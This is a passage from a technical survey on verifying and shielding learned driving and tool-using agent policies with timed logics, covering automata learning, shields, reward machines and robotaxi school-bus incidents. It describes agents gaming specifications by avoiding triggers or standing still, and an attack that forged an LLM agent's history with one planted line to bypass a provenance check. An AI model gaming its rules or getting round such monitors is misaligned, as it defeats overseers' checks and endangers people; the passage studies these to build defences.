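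The worst margin improved for only three of the six rules. It could hardly have improved for the track rule, because a single bad run in 100 keeps the worst value at −19. The reported averages fit exactly if every run that obeys this rule scores 1 and every run that breaks it scores −19. A car is either on the track or off it, so the margin does not measure how badly the car failed. For the rule on accelerating, the remaining violations were more severe on average than before (−2.13 compared with −1.56).

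Sakano and colleagues say they don't address coverage or rare events. All the racing runs were on one empty track under fixed conditions, and they differed only because the policy makes some choices at random. If the runs are independent, one failure in 100 means the violation probability could be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence, and this bound applies only to that track.

### Learning a timed automaton from behaviour

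One can also use the runs to build a timed automaton that behaves like the policy. A model checker could then check any formula against it, as it does with a vehicle automaton drawn by hand.

Most methods for this extend the L* algorithm, which learns untimed automata from two kinds of query. Waga (2023) does so in *Active Learning of Deterministic Timed Automata with Myhill-Nerode Style Characterization*. A membership query tests whether the system can produce a given sequence of events with given delays. For example, the sequence might be that V stops at the junction, a pedestrian steps out 1 unit later and leaves 2 units after that, and V enters at once. The tester can answer the query by running the policy with a scripted pedestrian. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton has exactly the same behaviours as the system. If it doesn't, the answer includes a counterexample,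 which is a sequence that only one of them can produce.

The learning program works in rounds:

1. It runs membership queries and groups together the histories that no tested continuation can tell apart.
2. It makes each group a location and proposes an automaton.
3. If an equivalence query returns a counterexample, the program uses it to split a group or correct a guard, and starts another round.

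Observing a neural policy is not enough to answer an equivalence query about it exactly. The usual substitute is a conformance test, which runs the policy and the proposed automaton on the same scenarios and compares their moves and timing. A finite set of tests can settle the question for an untimed machine with a known maximum number of states, but a neural network has no useful maximum of this kind.

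Timing makes this harder still, because delays can take any real value. Suppose the junction policy decides continuously and a pedestrian is on the crossing when V stops. If the pedestrian leaves at x = 1.5, V waits a little longer, but if the pedestrian leaves at x = 2.0, V enters at once. The behaviour changes at x = 1.8. Tests at 1.75 and 1.875 narrow the range containing this boundary, and each further test halves that range without reducing it to a single value. The program can identify the boundary exactly only if it may assume that all boundaries are multiples of some known unit, such as a tenth.

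The tester also can't see when a clock resets. One vehicle might count its 2 units of waiting from when it stops, while another restarts the count when a pedestrian leaves. On an empty road they behave identically. If a pedestrian leaves 1.5 units after they stop, the first enters at 2.0 and the second at 3.5. An early algorithm by An and others for automata with one clock therefore tried every combination of resets. A history of ten events has 1,024 combinations. *Active Learning of One-Clock Timed Automata using Constraint Solving* (Xu, An and Zhan, 2022) reports that the algorithm handled randomly constructed examples with at most six locations.

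One clock is also not enough for a policy that decides at fixed intervals, because it needs the decision clock d as well. Teng, Zhang and An (2024) give an algorithm for several clocks in *Learning Deterministic Multi-Clock Timed Automata*. They first assume a teacher who reveals the clock resets and then drop that assumption, but they leave large practical systems to future work. *A Myhill-Nerode Characterization and Active Learning for One-Clock Timed Automata* (2026) covers the simpler case of one clock.

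These algorithms learn deterministic automata, so they don't suit a policy that chooses its actions at random. There is also no well-known example of a timed automaton learned from a neural driving policy, so there is no established error rate for one.

Passive learning uses existing recordings instead of new queries. According to *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026), the main method is to merge states that the recordings don't distinguish, and the problem is computationally hard in general. A merge can be wrong if the recordings lack a run that would distinguish the two states.

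### From the automaton back to the policy

A proof about the learned automaton applies to the policy only if the two behave alike. Suppose all the pedestrians in the conformance tests cross within 3 units. In those tests, V always waits until the crossing is free, so the program learns the guard "x ≥ 2 and free". A model checker combines this automaton with pedestrians who may take 4 units and proves that V never enters while someone is crossing. The proof is correct for the automaton, but the real policy still drives off at x = 6.0 in front of the slow pedestrian.

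A bound on the difference closes this gap in part. For scenarios drawn at random,

P(policy breaks the rule) ≤ P(automaton breaks the rule) + P(they behave differently)

If a model checker has proved the rule for the automaton, the first term on the right is zero. The tester can bound the second with the zero-failure formula. If the final automaton and the policy agree on 100 new random scenarios, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that they differ in at most 2.95% of scenarios, and so that the policy breaks the rule in at most 2.95%. This is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) cites a PAC algorithm for timed automata with one clock.

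For a single rule, comparing the policy with an automaton gains nothing over statistical model checking. The automaton obeys the rule and the policy agreed with it in all 100 runs, so none of those runs broke the rule, and testing the rule on them directly gives the same 2.95% bound. The automaton helps when there are many rules, because one bound on the difference between it and the policy covers every formula that the model checker proves, including formulas written after the tests, without dividing the error probability among them. The automaton may also contain a violation that no run has shown, which the tester can then try to reproduce on the policy.

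A proof about the automaton applies to V in all scenarios only if the bound on their difference also holds in all scenarios. If V always entered within 0.1 time units of the automaton, a proof that the automaton waits at least 2.1 units would show that V waits at least 2. A finite number of black-box runs can't establish such a bound without assumptions about the policy, such as a limit on how quickly its behaviour can change with its inputs.

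## Enforcing a timed rule while the policy runs

Test runs can miss the junction policy's worst fault, in which the vehicle V drives off at x = 6.0 with a slow pedestrian in front of it. Another approach is to leave the policy unverified and add a shield, a component that blocks this move whenever the policy chooses it. The shield tracks the clocks and the surroundings and allows only actions that satisfy the rule.

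The designer has to work out in advance in which states the agent can still keep the rule, because checking only whether an action breaks it immediately is not enough. A car that closes in too fast on the car ahead may have broken no rule yet but already be unable to avoid a crash.

### The junction as a timed game

In a timed game, the agent can wait or take one of the edges it controls. A state is safe if the agent can obey the rule from there on, whatever the environment does.

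In a finite game, a program finds the safe states by elimination. It starts with the set K of all states that don't themselves break the rule. It then removes each state in which every action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The result is the largest set that satisfies

Safe = K ∩ {s : for some action a, every possible successor of s under a is in Safe}

The shield then allows in each state all the actions that are certain to stay inside:

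Shield(s) = {a : every possible successor of s under a is in Safe}

In a timed game, waiting counts as an action, and the program works with zones instead of single states. UPPAAL TIGA, the version of UPPAAL for timed games, solves these games exactly.

At the junction, V controls its own edges and the pedestrian P belongs to the surroundings. Suppose V has no deadline for entering and no guard on the edge from Stopped to Entering. The rule is that V is never in Entering with x < 2 or with someone on the crossing. The only states that break it are in Entering, and nothing can force V to go there, because V may always wait. All other states are therefore safe, and the shield follows directly:

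| V's location | Situation | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | any | keep approaching, stop |
| Stopped | x < 2, or someone on the crossing | wait |
| Stopped | x ≥ 2 and the crossing is free | wait, enter |

This is the guard "x ≥ 2 and free" from the hand-drawn automaton, now derived from the rule. With decisions every 0.1 units, the policy tries to enter at x = 1.9, and the shield makes it wait until 2.0. At x = 6.0 the shield holds V back until the slow pedestrian has left. Neither correction uses the network's weights. But the shield relies on sensors to detect whether the crossing is free, so it also fails when they miss a pedestrian.

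### Deadlines, progress and the accuracy of the model

This shield never forces V to enter, so it allows a policy that always waits. Adding "V eventually enters" to the rule doesn't help, because no finite wait violates that condition and so the shield never forbids waiting. A fixed strategy can guarantee progress by committing to a particular move, but then the policy no longer chooses that move.

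A time limit changes "eventually" to "never later than", which a shield can enforce. But the limit has to be achievable, and V can't always meet the original deadline of x ≤ 5 when a crossing may take 4 units. Every state in which V has just stopped is therefore unsafe, so the shield never lets V stop. In the model, V then stays in Approach forever, which satisfies the rule but only because the shield has blocked every useful action.

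A deadline of 6 works if pedestrians leave a gap of at least 1 unit between crossings. Suppose the crossing is free at x = 2 and a pedestrian could step out at any moment. Someone who stepped out at x = 2.5 might still be on the crossing at x = 6.5, after the deadline, so the shield must forbid waiting and allow only entering.

The shield with a deadline depends on the pedestrian model being right. If a real pedestrian steps out at x = 2 and needs 4.5 units to cross, more than the model's maximum of 4, V may neither wait nor enter at x = 6, so no permitted action remains. The shield without a deadline avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on how long a crossing takes.

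### Shields built from timed automata

In *It's Time to Play Safe: Shield Synthesis for Timed Systems*, Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) built shields of this kind from rules written as timed automata, and they describe two designs. A pre-shield sends the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, and the policy must act at once if the list doesn't include waiting. A post-shield lets the policy choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. The post-shield works with any black-box policy, while the pre-shield needs one that can take the list into account.

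A post-shield must also handle a policy that does nothing. When any further delay would take the system out of the safe states, the shield may act itself, because it can't determine whether the policy is about to act.

Handing control back to the policy after a fault is harder, because the policy may be in a different location from the one the shield assumes, or one of its clocks may show a different value. Bloem and colleagues run several fault models in parallel, each for one possible error, and discard those that no longer fit the policy's outputs. The shield returns control when all the remaining models have the same location and clock values. The method assumes a single temporary fault. It can need exponentially many fault models, and recovery may be impossible if the affected clock never resets.

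Post-shields have been tested on a line of cars in which the leader changed its acceleration at random and a learned controller drove the followers. The cars had to stay more than 5 and at most 200 metres apart, and the controller earned more reward for keeping them closer.

| Cars | Crashes in 1,000 runs without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a shield after training only | Reward with a shield during and after training |
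|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

No shielded run ended in a crash. The caption of the original table gives 10,000 runs, but the average times before a crash are consistent only with the 1,000 given in the text. With four cars, the shield reduced the reward by more than a third because it guards against any possible braking by the leader, however unlikely. With ten cars, it more than tripled the reward because the unshielded controller crashed in almost every run.

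### Sampled shields and UPPAAL Coshy

Exact solutions are available when time is the only continuous quantity. Once a model includes speed and position, computing which states can follow which becomes very slow or even undecidable. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) replaces this calculation with simulation. The method divides the state space into a grid of cells and simulates each action from evenly spaced points in each cell. It treats the cells that these simulations reach as the possible successors, then solves the resulting finite game.

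The main example is a bouncing ball that a player must keep in the air by hitting it. The player decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit it. With four sample points per dimension, building a shield took 19 minutes. On the same grid, building one with reachability analysis, which encloses every possible successor, took 41 hours.

The faster method can miss a successor that no sample point leads to, and may then allow an unsafe action. A test found an unsafe run when the grid had only two points per dimension. With four points per dimension, a million runs produced no violations, which puts the probability of a violation below about 0.0005% at 99% confidence. The player in these runs chose actions at random, to put more strain on the shield than a trained player would. The bound therefore applies to the random player, and a different policy might more often visit the states that the sampling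 missed.

*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) builds the method into UPPAAL. The user writes a safety query and specifies a range and number of cells for each relevant variable, and the tool produces a shield that UPPAAL's learning engine can use directly. The time between decisions may now vary, and the tool can compress the shield into an equivalent decision tree.

| Model | Time to build | Cells | Regions after compression |
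|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 218 s | 1,430,000 | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 1,430 s | 136,800 | 571 |
| Random walk against the clock | 82 s | 40,000 | 60 |
| Water tank | 0.1 s | 168 | 24 |

Compression matters for small on-board computers, but the choice of variables can help even more. When the grid used the ball's energy instead of its height, 1,300 cells were enough, and the tool built the shield in 5 seconds.

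In the ball example, the shield kept the ball in the air, and learning removed the unnecessary hits. A player trained only to avoid effort never hit the ball, and all 10,000 test runs failed. When trained under the shield, the player averaged about 35 hits in two minutes, and none of 10,000 runs failed.

A grid that is too coarse can leave no safe action anywhere. If one point in a large cell leads to failure under every action, the whole cell counts as unsafe, and this can spread to neighbouring cells until no safe ones remain. Brorholt and colleagues let the user choose the grid and decide which variables the shield may ignore, but ignoring the wrong variable can make the shield unsound.

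### Collision rules at sea

In ship navigation, researchers have enforced formalised traffic rules on a neural policy. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, used the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. When two ships are on a collision course, these rules usually require one to give way and the other to keep its course and speed. With shortened names and the study's values, the rule for giving way to a crossing ship is:

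□(lasting-crossing → (♦[0,130 s] give-way-turn ∧ ♦[60 s,200 s] ¬collision-course))

An encounter is "lasting" if it is predicted to continue for the first 60 seconds. A statechart, a finite automaton with nested states, tracks which rule currently applies. If the ship must keep its course, the shield allows only that action. If the ship must give way, a search program tries turns of at least 20 degrees and allows those that resolve the encounter, assuming the other ship holds its course. If the other ship could cause a collision within 180 seconds with any movement it can make, an emergency controller takes over.

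The paper compares policies trained with and without this shield on 600 constructed encounters and 49 taken from recorded traffic off the US coast. Some of the unshielded policies received a penalty for approaching other ships in ways the rules discourage.

| Training | Shield in use | Goal reached, constructed | Collisions, constructed | Violations per run, constructed | Goal reached, recorded |
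|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule penalty | no | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 83.1% |
| Rule penalty | no | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 84.7% |
| No rule penalty | added afterwards | 44.0% | 0 | 0 | 78.3% |
| Rule penalty | added afterwards | 47.6% | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| Under the shield | yes | 86.3% | 0 | 0 | 78.2% |

The penalty reduced violations only slightly, while the shield eliminated them. The proof covers the encounter rules, but the absence of collisions is an experimental result. The regulations don't define what it means to minimise the risk in an emergency, so there was no formal requirement to prove.

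The proof also assumes exactly two ships and perfect knowledge of the other ship's position and speed. With three ships, the regulations can require a ship to hold its course for one of the others and turn for the other, and they don't resolve this conflict. Even for two ships, Krasowski and Althoff had to tune the time limits by hand so that the rules could be satisfied.

### Shielding before or after learning

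The ship policies did far worse on the constructed encounters when the shield was added only after training, probably because the shield steers a ship into situations that an unshielded policy rarely met while learning. On recorded traffic, adding the shield during or after training made no significant difference. Those encounters were less critical, and the emergency controller intervened in only about 2% of steps, compared with 10% in the constructed ones.

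The 2023 study of sampled shields also supports applying the shield during training. (It uses "pre-shield" and "post-shield" for shields applied before and after learning, not for their position relative to the policy.) In a car-following task, a policy trained under the shield had a 39% lower cost than one shielded only after training. Brorholt and colleagues tried to reduce the difference by choosing better replacement actions when the shield added after training intervened, but this lowered the cost by at most 5%.

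The exception is the line of cars, where the controller trained without a shield and shielded later earned more reward at every length. Bloem and colleagues say more experiments are needed to explain this. Training under a shield also limits what the policy can explore. Early shielding probably helps most when the shield intervenes often. CommonUppRoad shields from the start, first computing the safe actions and then learning among them.

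### A language model at the wheel

A shield can also check manoeuvres that a language model proposes. In *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), the model receives a written description of the traffic and returns a ranked list of three manoeuvres, such as "decelerate, follow lane". The program translates each manoeuvre into LTL over finite runs. For example, "change to the left lane" becomes ♦□(in left lane), which means that the car reaches the lane within the planning period and stays there.

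The program then adds formalised German traffic rules and calculates which states the car can reach while satisfying the combined formula and avoiding other vehicles. If no state is left at some time step, the manoeuvre is impossible and the program tries the next one. If all three fail, the car carries out a fail-safe plan, usually braking. The calculated sets may be slightly too large, so a non-empty set doesn't prove that a suitable path exists. The long-term guarantee depends on the fail-safe plan, which the program computes in parallel.

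The rules required the car to keep a safe distance, obey the speed limit, and not brake abruptly without reason. The table gives results for dense traffic on a simulated four-lane motorway, from 30 runs of 30 steps each. GPT-4o chose the manoeuvres. DiLu is an earlier driving system that is based on a language model and has no formal checks.

| Method | Prediction of other cars | Runs without a collision | Steps without a collision or violation | Distance | Fail-safe steps |
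|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | none | 53.3% | 8.0 | 94.8 m | – |
| SanDRA, no traffic rules | most likely path | 73.3% | 10.9 | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| SanDRA, traffic rules | most likely path | 96.7% | 19.9 | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, no traffic rules | all possible paths | 100% | 14.1 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, traffic rules | all possible paths | 100% | 20.9 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

Collisions depended most on how the motion of other cars was predicted. The most likely path was based on those cars keeping their speed, and when they didn't, even emergency braking sometimes came too late. Adding the traffic rules reduced violations, but the car spent about a quarter of its time in fail-safe braking and covered a fifth less distance.

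The best version fully complied in only about 21 of 30 steps. Most simulations started with the car too close to the one ahead, so it broke the distance rule before making any decision. Two of the rules can also conflict. In one urban example, the car was approaching an intersection at 7.7 metres per second and could restore a safe distance only by braking harder than the rule on needless braking allowed. Lin and colleagues handle this by counting a fail-safe manoeuvre as a good reason to brake.

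GPT-4o needed more than 5 seconds to answer. Checking a manoeuvre took 0.033 seconds on average, and even checking all 12 possible combinations of manoeuvres was faster than waiting for the model. The language model therefore affects which manoeuvre is preferred, but safety doesn't depend on it.

### Temporal rules for tool-using agents

Language-model agents also act by calling software tools, for instance to look up an order or transfer money. The rules for these agents often have the form "never do X unless Y happened before". Enforcing such a rule doesn't require solving a game, because the agent can always refrain from X, just as V can always wait. The shield only has to check whether the history plus the proposed call would still satisfy the rule.

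*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions while the agent runs. For example, a shop's customer-service agent may open an order only if it has already identified the user and that user owns the order. A solver checks each call before it runs, and if the call breaks a rule, the language model has to generate another. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of tasks that complied with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share completed successfully rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and success from 66.1% to 70.6%. Enforcement didn't lower the success rate here, because the agent could usually find a permitted way to continue.

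Agent-C's rules cover order and stored data but don't use clocks. *Sapien* (2026) likewise allows a call only if the sequence so far could be the start of a sequence that its policy permits. Its policies are regular expressions extended to compare data between calls. *VIGIL* (2026) uses temporal policies over finite sequences of calls and reduces each enforcement decision to a single solver query.

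Real time bounds appear in Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They use a metric temporal logic that can also refer to individual data items. One of their rules counts a user's consent only if it is at most 24 hours old. In the notation of the German stop-sign rule, this is

□(action → O[0,24 h] consent)

Another rule concerns three device commands within 6 hours. The study checked recordings of past runs and blocked nothing, so it shows how to monitor timed rules rather than enforce them.

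Most of the recordings came from security benchmarks with no time stamps and few approvals. Five general rules without time limits, such as "no deletion without earlier approval", flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in one benchmark, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. With no approvals on record, the rules flagged every risky type of action. In banking tasks, where legitimate users also transfer money, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. A shield based on these rules would have blocked much of the agent's ordinary work.

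An attacker can also forge the history. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that checks where a piece of data, such as a payee's name, came from. Planting a single line of text let an attacker get past a simple version of this check in 94 to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the data to the specific lookup that produced it stopped the attack without flagging more harmless runs.

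## Where the specification fails for a learned agent

Model checking, testing and shielding all take the formula as given. With a hand-drawn automaton, a gap in the formula often does no harm, because the modeller has no reason to exploit it. But training searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward, and if the reward comes from the formula, exploiting a gap may be the easiest way to earn it.

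### Rules the agent can avoid triggering

The printed give-way formula for rule 170 is □((watch ∧ cross) → give-way), and nothing requires the vehicle to watch. The gap has no effect in the model of Alves and colleagues, because the vehicle's automaton always watches before it enters, but a learned policy can enter without watching.

Suppose that entering earns 10 points, each unit of time costs 1, and breaking the formula costs 20. Looking takes 1 unit. Someone is on the crossing in 30% of approaches, and giving way then takes 3 units. There is always a safe gap. With these invented numbers, the average scores are:

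| Behaviour | Printed formula | Repaired formula |
|---|---|---|
| Watches and gives way | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Watches and drives on regardless | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Never watches | 10.0 | −10.0 |

Under the printed formula, training favours the policy that never watches, even though it drives at a pedestrian in three out of ten approaches. The repaired formula is □(enter → (watch ∧ gap ∧ ¬cross)). It applies whenever the policy enters, which the policy must do to earn its 10 points.

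"Watch" is still unreliable. A network with a camera receives images all the time, so a programmer might set "watch" to true permanently, even if the images don't affect what the network does. The formula □(enter → (gap ∧ ¬cross)) is safer because it leaves "watch" out. The simulator can detect whether someone is crossing, so a policy that never looks now averages 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4 points, which is less than a policy that looks can score.

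Researchers first proposed temporal-logic rewards partly as a remedy for this kind of exploitation. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) describes how robots find ways to score highly that the designer didn't intend, and uses a formula's robustness margin as the reward instead of a hand-made score. This avoids mistakes in turning a rule into a number, but it doesn't correct a rule that leaves something out.

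Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, gives a small example. An agent crosses a frozen lake under the formula

♦goal ∧ □¬hole ∧ □(act → ♦reset)

The last clause requires an agent that visits a square labelled "act" to visit one labelled "reset" later. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves, earn the same reward and satisfy the formula. One visits "act" and then "reset". The other avoids "act", so the reset requirement does not apply to it.

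To tell such cases apart, Bacchiani makes "reset" impossible, which turns the last clause into □¬act. If a successful run still satisfies the formula, it satisfied the clause vacuously. The vacuity score is the share of successful runs in which this happens. At the junction, the same test turns the printed give-way formula into □¬(watch ∧ cross). A policy that never watches scores 1. A policy that always watches and gives way scores 0.7, because nobody is crossing in 70% of approaches. If the vehicle has no influence on who crosses, no compliant policy can score lower than 0.7, so the other 0.3 in the first policy's score comes from not watching.

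Bacchiani applied the audit to standard benchmarks and published systems, and distinguished six situations that a satisfaction rate does not separate. In some, the environment makes the clause irrelevant whatever the agent does, while in others the agent has learned an empty way of complying although an equally good alternative existed.

Bacchiani proves that it can be misleading to instead weaken the reset clause, retrain, and see whether the behaviour changes. The route that avoids "act" is optimal with or without the clause, so any difference between the two trained policies may reflect only how the algorithm breaks ties.

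### Compliance by standing still

A vehicle that never enters also satisfies the repaired formula. If the reward is 1 for satisfying the formula and 0 otherwise, an agent can get the full reward without any risk by staying at the line.

The obvious remedy is to require the vehicle to enter eventually after it arrives, □(arrive → ♦enter), but this rule changes meaning in training because episodes end. Bacchiani uses a version of LTL for finite runs, in which "eventually" means "at the last step or earlier". A 60-second episode therefore sets a 60-second deadline for entering, which nobody chose. A policy that can observe the time may learn to force its way in during the last few seconds, much as the bridge policy learned to save on maintenance near the end of its plan.

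An explicit deadline can conflict openly with the safety rule, as it did for the shield when a pedestrian took longer to cross than the model allowed. The designer can rank safety strictly above progress, but then the policy accepts any delay to avoid even the smallest risk. If the detector never reports a probability of exactly zero, V stays at the line forever. The designer can instead attach a penalty to each rule, so that the policy trades one off against the other.

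### Timed reward machines

*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) provides a notation for such penalties that includes time bounds. A reward machine is a finite automaton that follows the events of a run and gives rewards, so the reward can depend on earlier events. A timed reward machine adds the clocks, guards and resets of a timed automaton. Each edge can carry a one-off reward, and each state can carry a reward or penalty per unit of time. The agent chooses a delay with every action, for instance "wait 2 units, then enter".

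A machine for the junction might start when V stops and resets x:

| State or event | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| V is waiting | none | −1 per unit of time |
| V enters | crossing free, x ≥ 2 | +10 |
| V enters | crossing free, x < 2 | −10 |
| V enters | someone is crossing | −10 |

Without the discount that Roy and colleagues apply to later rewards, V earns 8 points on an empty road if it enters at x = 2 and loses 11.9 if it enters at x = 1.9. V loses a point for each unit of time it stands still, so it no longer benefits from doing so.

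The numbers also limit how long V will wait. With someone on the crossing, entering at once scores −10, whereas waiting another w units and then entering legally scores 10 − w. Entering at once is therefore better whenever w is more than 20. One pedestrian never takes that long, but a crowd leaving a station might, and under the best policy V would then drive into the crowd. With a penalty of 1,000, the limit rises to 1,010 units.

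Roy and colleagues train with Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. If clocks take only whole-number values, the table can include those values directly. With real-valued clocks, there may be no best policy. For example, if the condition were x > 2 instead of x ≥ 2, entering at 2.01 would beat entering at 2.1, 2.001 would beat 2.01, and so on. Since the best moments tend to lie at the edges of regions, Roy and colleagues let the agent choose among the regions' whole-number corners and points just beside them.

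This keeps learning manageable. For one taxi task with 500 environment states, the combined model had 127,500 states with whole-number clocks, of which training visited only 910. With real-valued clocks, it had over 23 million states, of which training visited only 2,990.

A policy that acts at the edge of a region has no margin for error. If V has learned to enter at exactly x = 2.0 and its clock runs slightly fast, it enters too early and breaks the rule. The trainer can allow for this by requiring, say, 2.2 units.

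Another experiment compared a timed reward machine with a pass-or-fail monitor. A taxi had to pick up a passenger after at least 12 time units, reach a green zone within the next 15, and deliver the passenger within 15 more. The agent learned the task reliably when it was rewarded for each stage, but not when its only reward was 1 point for completing everything on time. This is a single task in a small grid world, but it illustrates a trade-off. With the pass-or-fail reward and no discount, the highest-scoring policy is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Rewarding each stage makes learning easier but removes that guarantee, because the best policy then depends on the reward values the designer picks.

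### When "crossing" is a classifier's output

In the junction model, "cross" is a fact. In a vehicle, the software has only a detector's report, which we can call "seen". A check of the software can prove

□(enter → ¬seen)

while the traffic rule requires □(enter → ¬cross). The second formula follows from the first only if □(cross → seen) also holds, meaning that the detector never misses anyone. Without that, a correct proof about the vehicle's beliefs is compatible with a collision.

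A waiting vehicle checks its detector repeatedly, and each check is another chance to miss a pedestrian. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 1 reading out of 1,000, independently each time, and V enters at the first clear reading after its 2 units are up. While someone takes 4 units to cross, V makes 8 decisions at half-unit intervals, and the chance of at least one miss is 0.8%. With decisions every tenth of a unit, the chance is 3.9%. More frequent decisions reduce sampling errors in timing but make a missed pedestrian more likely.

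In practice, misses come in runs, because a parked van that hides a pedestrian in one image usually hides them in the next. Requiring three clear readings in a row therefore doesn't make false starts extremely rare, as it would if misses were independent.

A misread sign can also stop a rule from applying. Manas and colleagues mention attacks in which small changes to an image make a network read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The stop-sign formula then doesn't apply as far as the vehicle can tell, so V can drive through without violating it.

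Training adds another difficulty because the policy learns how much uncertainty to accept. Under the junction machine, entering when the crossing has probability q of being occupied earns 10 − 20q on average. If waiting 3 more time units guaranteed that the crossing was free, waiting would earn 7. The best policy therefore enters whenever q is below 15%, a threshold the rule does not specify.

Conformal prediction can make the proposition more cautious by returning a set of possible labels instead of one. According to Manas and colleagues, the set contains the true label with a probability that the user chooses. This probability is an average over situations like those used for calibration, so it isn't a guarantee for each pedestrian. V could treat the crossing as occupied whenever the set includes "pedestrian". Large sets would make V wait needlessly, but one method that Manas and colleagues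 describe shrinks the sets by up to 80% without making them less likely to contain the true label.

### Assumptions about other road users

A proof about a junction model also depends on how the other road users behave in it. An assume-guarantee statement writes this condition into the result. For the junction network with urgent entry, it is:

(crossings take at most 4 units ∧ pedestrians leave gaps of at least 1 unit) → □(stopped → ♦[0,6] enter)

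Several earlier results have assumptions that one can write out in the same way:

| Assumption | Guarantee that depends on it | How traffic can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings take at most 4 units | V enters within 6 units of stopping | A pedestrian walks slowly or turns back |
| Nobody steps out once the junction is declared free | No road user is crossing after the vehicle has entered | Someone steps out late |
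| The detector gives every pedestrian a score of at least 0.8 | The junction policy never enters in front of a pedestrian, for x up to 5 | A van half hides the pedestrian |
| The car ahead brakes no harder than 10.5 m/s² | The safe-distance formula prevents a collision | The car ahead hits something and stops at once |

Once the assumptions are explicit, the vehicle can monitor them while it drives. A crossing that lasts 4.5 units breaks no traffic rule, but the proof no longer covers the situation. Engineers can also see which guarantees to recheck when they change a component.

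A learned agent can exploit this form too, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Suppose V creeps towards the crossing and a pedestrian stops halfway. The pedestrian now takes more than 4 units to cross, so V has satisfied the statement by breaking its assumption. One remedy is to assume only things that V can't influence. Another is to write G W ¬A instead of A → G, so that the guarantee G must hold at least until the assumption A fails. A rule without assumptions, such as staying behind the line while anyone is on the crossing, can cover the time after A fails.

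### Justified breaches

Sometimes a driver has good reason to break a rule. Suppose a van has broken down in V's lane and a solid line separates V from oncoming traffic. The formula □¬cross-line keeps V behind the van until someone tows it away. Adding an exception gives

□(cross-line → (blocked ∧ oncoming-clear))

A learned policy can exploit any looseness in the definition of "blocked". If "blocked" means that the vehicle ahead has been stationary for 10 seconds, the policy may also pull out to pass a queue at a red light.

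Ranking the rules, as a rulebook does, has the same difficulty as the exception. If the order is "avoid collisions, keep to the line, make progress", V waits behind the van forever. If progress ranks above the line, V passes the van but also passes the queue. No fixed order of these three rules works in both cases, because the cases differ only in why the vehicle ahead has stopped. This supports Alves and Schwammberger's view that priorities depend on the situation, and it means that V must be able to recognise the situation.

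One system in the survey by Manas and colleagues looks up the local traffic law and uses a language model to interpret it. In the survey's example, a school bus has its lights flashing, and the model's output is that the vehicle should stop. Robotaxis have since broken this rule on public roads. In the first known cases, the software already tried to follow the rule but gave priority to another duty.

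### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came to a school bus that had stopped in Atlanta with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. In its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA considered earlier incidents likely because the fleet was covering about 2 million miles a week.

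Waymo explains the behaviour in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software includes features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While the car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify it as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it move off. The features already existed, but they caused this behaviour only after an August 2025 release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions.

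In the notation of the junction rules, the two duties are

□(bus-signals → ¬pass) and □(impeding → make-way)

and they conflict if making way involves passing the bus. The new predictor made "impeding" true in situations where it had previously been false, which exposed the conflict. An assume-guarantee statement for the make-way feature would have listed the predictor's behaviour as an assumption, giving engineers a reason to retest the feature when the predictor changed.

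After the remedy, the car no longer ranks making way above staying stopped for a school bus. In effect, the second duty became □((impeding ∧ ¬bus-signals) → make-way). Waymo installed the update on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

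On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed another school bus for a different reason. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

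This car satisfied both duties according to its own information, because the assistant's answer had set "bus-signals" to false. Reordering the priorities can't prevent such a violation. A proof about the car's decisions would not have revealed it either, unless it included the assistant's errors.

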